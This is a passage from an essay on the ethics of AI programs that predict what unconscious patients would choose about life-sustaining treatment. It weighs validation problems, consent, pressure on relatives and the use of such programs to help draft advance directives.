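The travel adviser could learn what the traveller wanted from the traveller's own refusals. If S's husband rejects a prediction of what S would choose, he shows only what he believes or wants, so a program that learned from his reaction would gradually become a model of him rather than S.

The outcome cannot show who was right either. If doctors stop the feeding, S dies. If they continue and she somehow recovers, her illness may have changed her so much that her answer would not show what she wanted before she fell ill.

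Researchers at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, are developing models from patient records to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, the project's leader, Ahmad, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. This excludes patients who die, and those saved by a treatment are probably more likely to say they wanted it. Ahmad hopes the models will eventually be right about two thirds of the time, which is roughly as often as relatives are.

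Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could compare a prediction made from earlier data with what these patients say shortly before they lose that ability. That would be a better test than asking healthy people to imagine a coma, because wishes change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A program that perfectly reproduced patients' earlier answers could therefore still be wrong about what many of them would want when the decision had to be made.

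### A prediction is not permission

A correct prediction that a patient would refuse tube feeding is not a refusal by the patient, just as a man who is certain that his neighbour would lend him her ladder doesn't have her permission until she gives it. Some critics add that respecting a patient requires appreciating her reasons, which a program cannot do.

Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for the program than for people. If a relative correctly reports what a patient said last week, doctors will act on it even if he doesn't know why she said it. The relative's judgement isn't the patient's permission either. When she can't give permission, the realistic choice is between ways of estimating her wishes.

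This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the program's estimate but accepts a relative's. It is weaker if the patient appointed the relative herself, because she then authorised that person to decide, and no prediction can supply that authorisation, however accurate it is.

She could give a program similar standing by naming it in her advance directive, and some people might want to. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Others would hate having a computer judge them by their age, religion or old posts. The philosopher Mainz argues that people's preferences about how others decide for them also deserve respect, which is a strong reason to make any predictor voluntary.

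### Old messages and present wishes

S wrote her emails when she was healthy and had probably never thought about tube feeding. Critics also point out that people often use social media to present their lives as they want others to see them. A person's life story may not help much either, because *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that it was a poor guide to end-of-life preferences.

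Earp and colleagues answer that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor, and that a directive may be many years old. A program could use messages from the last few weeks. Old evidence and self-presentation are therefore not problems unique to the program, but a directive has the clear advantage that the patient was choosing a treatment when she wrote it.

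Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. Both kinds of case are easy to imagine. A predictor would be unnecessary if a patient had once written that she would never want a feeding tube, because her family could read the message. If she had written only about films and holidays, the program might have too little information to help.

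It is also somewhat unclear what the program should predict. Suppose a patient always refused injections because she was terrified of needles, though she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that the program should follow her deeper values and give her the injection. That seems right, but it makes the predictor harder to test. The studies of CPR, cancer treatment and kidneys all scored predictions against people's stated or simulated choices, which can reflect fears as well as values.

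### Relief and pressure on relatives

Deciding whether someone lives or dies can be very distressing, especially for a relative who feels solely responsible. A prediction might relieve some of that burden. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions, and 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

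But relatives could feel relieved because they have let the machine decide. A relative who feels unable to choose may accept its answer without asking whether it fits the patient, and automation bias could make a confident-sounding answer hard to resist. Language models can sound equally confident whether or not good evidence supports their answers. Earp and colleagues want the program to show how uncertain its predictions are, and families to receive counselling on how to use it.

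Relatives who disagree with the prediction might feel that they now have to prove the computer wrong. Some of the surrogates interviewed also worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons, and that a family can choose not to see the prediction. A disagreement might even help a relative notice that he is asking for what he wants rather than what the patient would want.

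The option not to see the prediction protects a family only if the doctors don't see it either. A doctor who knows that the program predicts a 90% chance that the patient would refuse may press the relatives harder, even if nobody mentions the number. It would be safer for the relatives to record their own view and reasons before anyone sees the prediction. The heart-sound experiment suggests that this wouldn't stop them from giving up a correct judgement, but their original view would at least be on record.

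### Asking while she can still answer

Some critics would rather spend the money on getting more people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues note that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

A predictor could instead help people write their directives. Ballantyne and Style have suggested that it draft a directive for the person to correct and approve while she is well. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a similar system, which gives someone an imagined situation, predicts whether she would choose CPR, explains the prediction using her stated goals and earlier answers, and uses her feedback in the next round.

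This is the most promising use of these programs, because it answers both main objections. The person can correct a mistaken inference, and if she approves the directive, it records her own decision. The program's suggestions may still influence her answers, as with the meeting scheduler, and she may change her mind later. This approach also can't help someone like S, who fell ill before anybody asked her.

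### Final authority over someone else's life

A traveller's final authority protects her because she knows her own goals better than the app does. A surrogate's authority can't protect the patient in quite the same way, because he too is estimating the patient's goals, and in tests so far he has been right about as often as a program, or slightly less often. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people agreed their partner's wishes should decide the choice but could not entirely put their own wishes aside.

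Hubbard and Greenblum conclude that a program should replace the family if it proves more accurate and less biased. The evidence is far too weak to justify doing so, since no study has tested a predictor against the confirmed wishes of patients who had lost the ability to decide. Even proven accuracy would not settle the question, because somebody has to judge which mistake would be worse for this patient, notice facts the program lacks, and answer to the rest of the family for the decision.

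A surrogate's final authority is therefore best understood as a responsibility he holds on the patient's behalf. He can reject a prediction, but he needs a reason that concerns her, such as her telling him after her aunt's stroke that she would want to be kept alive. His being unable to bear losing her is not enough unless she would have wanted his feelings to count, as many people would.

S's husband and her parents disagree about what she would choose. A figure showing that 70% of similar women would refuse tube feeding gives them a starting point, but they still wouldn't know whether S would refuse it. An email from her about someone in the same condition would be more informative, and a program that found it could leave them to read it and decide what she meant.
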